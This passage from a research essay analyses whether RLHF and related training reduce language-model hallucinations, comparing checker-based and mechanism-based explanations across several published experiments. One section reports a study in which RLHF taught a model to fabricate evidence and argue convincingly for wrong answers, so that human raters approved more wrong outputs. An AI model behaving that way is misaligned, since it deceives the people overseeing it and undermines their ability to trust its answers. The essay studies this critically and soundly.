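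The measurements also changed. Vectara replaced both its documents and its prompt in 2025, so GPT-5's rates of 1.4 percent on the old documents and over 10 percent on the new ones don't show that the model got worse. Cheng and colleagues also introduced new judges for FACTS Grounding. In addition, developers can tune their models to a public judge. Vectara's own Mockingbird model, for instance, ranked fifth on a leaderboard scored by Vectara's classifier, with a rate of 0.9 percent, although that may just be because it was built for the task.

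Differences in how leaderboards treat refusals add a further bias. Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate and reports them separately, while accuracy tests count them as failures. If training made a model refuse more often in both settings, its summaries would appear to improve and its recall would appear to decline, even if its reading ability and knowledge stayed the same.

Researchers would need several sizes of one open model, saved at each stage of training, to separate these influences. They could score every version on the same documents and closed-book questions, count contradictions, additions, false answers and abstentions separately, and check a sample by hand. If larger models' summaries had fewer errors before any feedback training, that would support the capability account in a way that current leaderboards cannot.

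## Training experiments that change the checker or the error

Training experiments can separate causes that are confounded in error trends. Researchers can train several copies of one model for the same number of steps, changing only the task or what the checker can detect.

### Four training runs

The full design needs four copies of a model. Two are trained on a document task, such as summarising the Lisbon article, and two on answering questions from memory. In each pair, one copy has an informed checker, which can consult the article or a verified answer, and the other has a blind checker, which sees only the question and the output.

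| Task | Checker | Verifiability view predicts | Mechanism view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Informed | Errors fall | Errors fall |
| Document | Blind | Errors stay or rise | Errors fall if the training favours using the document |
| Memory | Informed | Errors fall as far as in the document task | Abstention rises, recall improves somewhat, missing facts stay missing |
| Memory | Blind | Errors stay or rise | Errors change little |

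The views disagree most about a document task with a blind checker and a memory task with an informed one. If *F* is the fall in the error rate in each run, with D for document, M for memory, + for informed and − for blind, the results reduce to two numbers:

checker effect = ½ [(*F*_D+ + *F*_M+) − (*F*_D− + *F*_M−)]

document effect = ½ [(*F*_D+ + *F*_D−) − (*F*_M+ + *F*_M−)]

If the verifiability view is right, the checker effect should be large and the document effect close to zero. On the mechanism view, the document effect should be positive. The checker effect could also be positive, but it should come from the memory task, where an informed checker can teach the model to abstain and somewhat improve its recall. Researchers would also need to count correct answers, because a model can make fewer false statements just by saying less.

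### Memory tasks with an informed checker

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models on prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, they collected up to ten web pages. A larger model compared each answer with passages from those pages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found one. In long answers, the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's claims that were false fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, a relative reduction of 39.3 percent.

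The model achieved this cut mostly by leaving out false claims, and better recall contributed almost nothing. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5.

Short questions gave the same result. The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The percentages of right answers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

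| Test | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

Wrong answers fell only because the model abstained more often. When the researchers told it to guess, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6 percent against 20.2 on PopQA), so training had neither added nor removed facts.

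The reward helps to explain this, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earned 1, the same as a right answer. Under the formula for reinforcement learning given earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β) and then rescales. The ratio of right answers to abstentions stays the same, and only false answers become less likely relative to the other two. Suppose the original model gets a question right 60 percent of the time, gets it wrong 38 percent of the time and abstains 2 percent of the time. If training removed all the false answers, the model would be right 97 percent of the time. On a question where it was originally wrong 95 percent of the time and otherwise abstained, it would always abstain.

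On this account, recall should have improved at least on the training questions, but no improvement carried over to new ones. Yang and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded only right answers, improved recall on new questions. Rewarding silence as much as the right answer, as the other experiment did, may have removed most of the pressure to recall.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same models with a judge that scored overall quality from 0 to 10. This judge was close to being unable to detect factual errors, since correcting one in a sample answer raised the score by only 0.1. After this training, false claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 percent, and wrong short answers fell by only about 2 points. This is strong support for the verifiability view in memory tasks, since the original model and the type of training were the same. But one checker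 was told to look for contradictions and the other to judge quality, so the lack of evidence may explain only part of the difference.

Other experiments with informed checkers produced different mixtures of silence and recall. *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH, a method in which a checking model compares each statement with Wikipedia. RLFH applies the reward to the words that made the statement rather than to the whole answer, and it also rewards informative statements. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The score is the percentage of stated facts that were correct, adjusted for very short answers.

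| Test | Score | Questions answered | Correct facts per answer | False facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 56.9 → 65.5 | 91.0% → 64.5% | 7.4 → 13.1 | 6.3 → 8.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 66.9 → 68.3 | 97.9% → 95.3% | 13.1 → 23.4 | 6.6 → 11.0 |
| Biographies | 34.7 → 47.4 | 83.0% → 69.2% | 15.7 → 18.1 | 27.7 → 19.2 |

The accuracy score rose on every test, but on two of them the average answer contained more false claims than before because it contained more claims overall. The model also declined more questions, though the scoring program may have counted some hedged answers as refusals. An accuracy score can therefore rise even when a model makes more false claims and declines more questions.

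RLFH also includes a rare test of a checker no more capable than the model it checks. When Vicuna-7B judged output from the same kind of model with access to the documents, the HotpotQA score reached 69.7, higher than with the larger Mixtral model (65.5) or GPT-4 (63.8). The comparison isn't fair, because the answers became much shorter and GPT-4 used a simpler checking procedure. But it suggests that having the evidence can matter more than the checker's ability, as the verifiability view predicts.

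Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had a program look up each reference in two scholarly databases. In a test on 47 references, the program accepted no fabricated ones. After training, the share of fabricated references in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical questions fell from 85.5 to 76.7 percent. Across 160 answers, the number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while fabricated ones fell only from about 990 to 945. Unlike in the Qwen3 experiment, nearly all the improvement came from recalling more real references. However, the program checked only that a paper existed, and on one niche question the model shifted towards citing famous papers on other subjects.

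The effect of training with an informed checker depends on which answers the model already tends to give. This model could have scored higher by citing nothing, since an answer without references scored −1 and its average score before training was −1.56. But it kept citing seven or eight works per answer, perhaps because it rarely produced answers without references, so training had few to reinforce.

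### Why silence comes first

Abstention is easier to learn than recall, partly because of the common training method that favours answers scoring above the average for their group. The method also divides each answer's distance from that average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a group contains seven false answers, which earn −1, and one "I don't know", which earns 0. The abstention's adjusted reward is

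(0 − (−0.875)) / 0.331 = 2.65

Each false answer gets −0.38. If the abstention earned −0.9 instead of 0, the adjusted rewards would be exactly the same, because the standard deviation shrinks with the gap between the two rewards. So in groups without a right answer, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the penalty for a false answer pushes the model equally hard towards abstaining.

*KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. Once every sampled answer to a question is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. A developer who counted only false statements might mistake this collapse for an improvement.

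### More accurate answers, less accurate models

If open-domain errors persist because raters cannot tell which answer is more accurate, training on more accurate answers should help. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies. They generated one set of training biographies with the pretrained model alone and another with the same model and retrieved documents. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other, without a separate reward model. The table shows the average number of correct and false facts in biographies of 183 people.

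| Model | Correct share | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no documents | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Trained on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Trained on document-backed biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, fact-checker chose among its own biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, document-backed preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

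Training on document-backed demonstrations lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with training on the model's own biographies, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell much more after DPO, and the model stated far more falsehoods. Yet the preferred biographies were more accurate on average, so a rater with perfect knowledge would usually have made the same choices.

This favours the mechanism view. The model could imitate the confident detail of the document-backed biographies but could not look up the facts behind it. Longer examples don't obviously explain the result, since the model with documents stated about 35 facts per biography and the one without stated about 36. After DPO, the total rose to about 48.

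But the same experiment also supports the verifiability view. Accuracy rose when a fact-checker with access to documents chose among biographies the model had written from memory. Better checking helped when the model could already produce the preferred answer, and hurt when that answer contained facts the model might not have. Giving raters a search engine, the remedy the verifiability view suggests, may therefore fail if they rank answers from a system that is better informed than the model being trained.

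### Document tasks with a weak checker

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a weak checker in a setting where the relevant text was available to raters. Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and the other on the preferences of chatbot users.

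Afterwards, 35 raters judged outputs from before and after training. They could read the passage but had only three minutes per output, and they used all of that time. The model's choices were hardly more accurate after training, but the raters' approval rate rose by 6.0 points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second. Their approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, respectively. The trained model had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for the wrong answer.

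These raters measured the effect of training but did not supply the rewards. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so time pressure cannot explain that reward model's faults.

The raters saw the passage, but the model may not have. The paper's list of training data includes only the question and the two options as the model's input, and the first reward model did not receive the passage either. However, some of the arguments quote the passage, which suggests that the model did see it. If the model had to answer without the passage, it was relying on memory or guessing, and the experiment provides little evidence about why models misread documents.

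The researchers' programming task avoids this difficulty because the prompt contains the full problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly what human raters checked. Correctness again barely improved, but approval rose by 14.3 points, and raters accepted 47.9 percent of wrong programs, up from 29.6 percent. When the reward required a program to pass every test, correctness rose.

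That contrast is good evidence for the verifiability view outside factual questions. The model had the information it needed, but it improved only when the checker could detect its mistakes. However, writing a program takes much more than copying a detail from the prompt, so a checker that can't detect mistakes might do less harm in a simple summary, where the model mostly has to keep to the text.

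### Better reading without a judge

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) improved performance on long documents without having anyone judge the training answers. Their method, RetMask, switches off a model's retrieval heads and collects the damaged model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. DPO then trains the intact model to prefer its own answers to the damaged model's.

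The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores on HELMET, a set of long-input tasks, at a length of 128,000 tokens. The rows differ in where the rejected answers came from.

| Source of rejected answers | All tasks | Citing sources | Ranking passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 |
| Model without retrieval heads | 48.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 |
| Model without an equal number of other heads | 47.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 |
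| Intact model, chosen by an AI judge | 46.1 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 30.5 |

Gains in citing sources and ranking passages depended on masking the retrieval heads. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so the model got better at using long documents without training on them. This supports the mechanism view that a model already has the components for reading and that training can make it use them better. After training, the masked heads' copying scores were higher by an average of 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other heads' scores hardly changed. This qualifies the earlier finding that later training barely changes retrieval heads.

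The case for a reduction in closed-domain errors is weaker. HELMET measures task performance and does not count contradictions or unsupported additions. On summaries, the task closest to the Lisbon example, masking other heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads. The gains were also smaller for Qwen3-8B, where masking random heads did slightly better at the longest length. With the same amount of data, RetMask beat a method based on an AI judge by only 0.2 points at 128,000 tokens and did slightly worse at 64,000.

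RetMask only approximates the blind checker in the four-run design. Nobody inspected the answers for errors, but the researchers knew which ones came from a damaged model and used that label in training to mark the answer that was probably worse. The result counts against the strict claim that document tasks improve only when a checker can detect mistakes, but it does not show that ordinary feedback from blind raters would have the same effect.

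### One informed checker for both tasks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave one judging model reference texts for both the document task and the memory task. The model in training could read those texts only in the document task. An answer earned the main reward only if the judge found support for every claim. The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or false before and after training.

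| Test | Source of the answer | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Document | 14.8 → 6.0 | 16.4 → 6.9 |
| Biographies | Memory | 80.9 → 72.8 | 71.3 → 24.3 |
| LongFact | Memory | 15.3 → 8.8 | 10.1 → 2.7 |

With MiMo, document errors fell by 59 percent and errors from memory by 10 and 42 percent, the uneven reduction that the mechanism view predicts. With Qwen3, document errors fell by 58 percent and errors from memory by 66 and 73 percent. An informed checker can therefore reduce errors from memory at least as much as document errors, as the verifiability view predicts, but it did so in only one of the two models.

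Much of the improvement again came from the models making fewer claims. Qwen3 declined about 30 percent of the biography requests and MiMo about 20 percent. Their answers about documents also got shorter, from 14.2 to 5.4 claims for MiMo and from 8.5 to 4.2 for Qwen3, so better reading may not explain the whole fall in document errors.

Short-answer questions show more clearly whether errors fell because the model abstained or because it recalled more answers correctly. On TriviaQA, Qwen3's wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 percent and its right answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent, so better recall accounted for about a third of the fall. On the much harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6 to 13.0 percent, while right answers also fell slightly, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected score than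 abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 10 percent. On SimpleQA, the model's chance was rarely that high.

The caution was easily lost. In a separate test, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model stopped declining unanswerable questions altogether.

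The study also has no blind checker, and each model was trained on all the tasks in one run, so caution learned on one task could have spread to another. The same judge was used in training and to score the document test, while a different model with a search engine scored the long answers written from memory. This may have favoured the document results.

### The closest experiment to all four runs

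No published study appears to have run all four cases with properly matched checkers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It trained two models on factual questions and tested them on four question sets, with and without retrieved documents. One form of training followed InstructGPT's approach to human feedback. Others used a reward based on whether the answer was correct, and scored an abstention either the same as a wrong answer or halfway between right and wrong. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

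| Training | False: from memory | False: with documents | Right: from memory | Right: with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 54.1 | 32.1 | 37.7 |
| Demonstrations of correct answers | 75.2 | 58.9 | 24.8 | 41.1 |
| Human-feedback method | 57.8 | 49.6 | 20.7 | 42.9 |
| Correctness reward, abstaining counts as wrong | 63.3 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| Correctness reward, abstaining is neutral | 20.5 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 44.4 |

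If we treat the human-feedback method as the weaker checker and the last row as the informed one, the checker effect on false answers is 34 points and the document effect is only 6. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the checker effect is 40 points and the document effect is −7, meaning false answers fell further without documents. These figures seem to strongly support the verifiability view.

In the fourth row, the reward still depended on correctness, but abstaining no longer earned any. False answers from memory rose from 53.1 to 63.3 percent, more than after the human-feedback method. Llama declined 14.8 percent of these questions before training and almost none afterwards. As abstentions fell, right answers rose by 4.6 points and false ones by 10.2. An informed checker therefore reduced false statements from memory only when the reward also made it worthwhile to abstain, as the guessing view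 predicts.

The results for right answers are different, and closer to the mechanism view. Under the same correctness reward, right answers rose by 14.5 points with documents and 4.6 points without. For Qwen2.5, the gains were 9.3 and 5.9 points. Training a model to find an answer in the retrieved text was easier than training it to recall one, even though the checker could judge both.

Demonstrations also had uneven effects. Training Llama on correct answers raised false statements by 22.1 points without documents and 4.8 points with them. For Qwen2.5, the increases were 17.3 and 12.6 points. No rater compared outputs in this training, so raters' mistakes cannot explain the difference. The difference fits the suggestion that demonstrations containing facts a model doesn't know teach it to guess.

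Several problems keep this experiment from being decisive. The graders judged whether an answer was true, not whether it agreed with the retrieved documents. Those documents can be irrelevant or wrong, so a false answer could still agree with them. The human-feedback method and the correctness reward also differ in more than their ability to detect errors, and either may have detected errors at different rates with and without documents.

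### A complete test

A better experiment would use the same questions for both tasks. For example, the model would answer "In which city did the museum buy the letter?" with the Lisbon article in one task and from memory in the other. Researchers would first teach the model some of the facts through further pretraining on invented articles and withhold the others, so they would know which errors were recall failures and which were knowledge-gap errors.

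All four copies would start from the same model, trained on the same demonstrations, including some that abstain. The number of steps, the length limit and the reward for abstaining would also be the same. One judging model would serve as both the informed checker, which sees the article, and the blind checker, which doesn't. Because the facts are invented, the blind checker could not already know them. Researchers would measure how often each version approves true and false answers, and adjust the judge until the rates match across the two tasks. Flipping labels at random would be a poor way to create the blind checker, because random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones.

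The whole set of experiments would need to run twice, once with no credit for abstaining and once with enough credit that abstaining scores better on average than a poor guess. Otherwise, a large checker effect could again come from the reward for abstaining. Another copy of the model, rewarded at random, would show how much change comes from the extra training alone.

After training, researchers would test every copy on new questions and articles and count contradictions, unsupported additions, false answers, right answers and abstentions separately. They would also make each copy guess where it had abstained, to separate recall from caution, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. With 5,000 questions per copy and error rates near 30 percent, random variation in the choice of questions would shift the estimated checker and document effects by about 1.3 points either way.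 Results also vary between training runs, so each run would need several repeats.

The results could count against either view:

- The verifiability view would be in trouble if source-contradicting errors fell as far with the blind checker as with the informed one. It would also be in trouble if false answers from memory fell much less than document errors although the informed checker detected both equally well and abstaining earned credit.
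- The mechanism view would be in trouble if false answers from memory fell as far as document errors with no rise in abstention and no loss of detail. A failure to reduce document errors with the blind checker would also count against its strong form, provided that the informed checker did reduce them.
- If false answers from memory fell only when abstaining earned credit, while right answers rose mainly in the document task, each view would be right about a different quantity.
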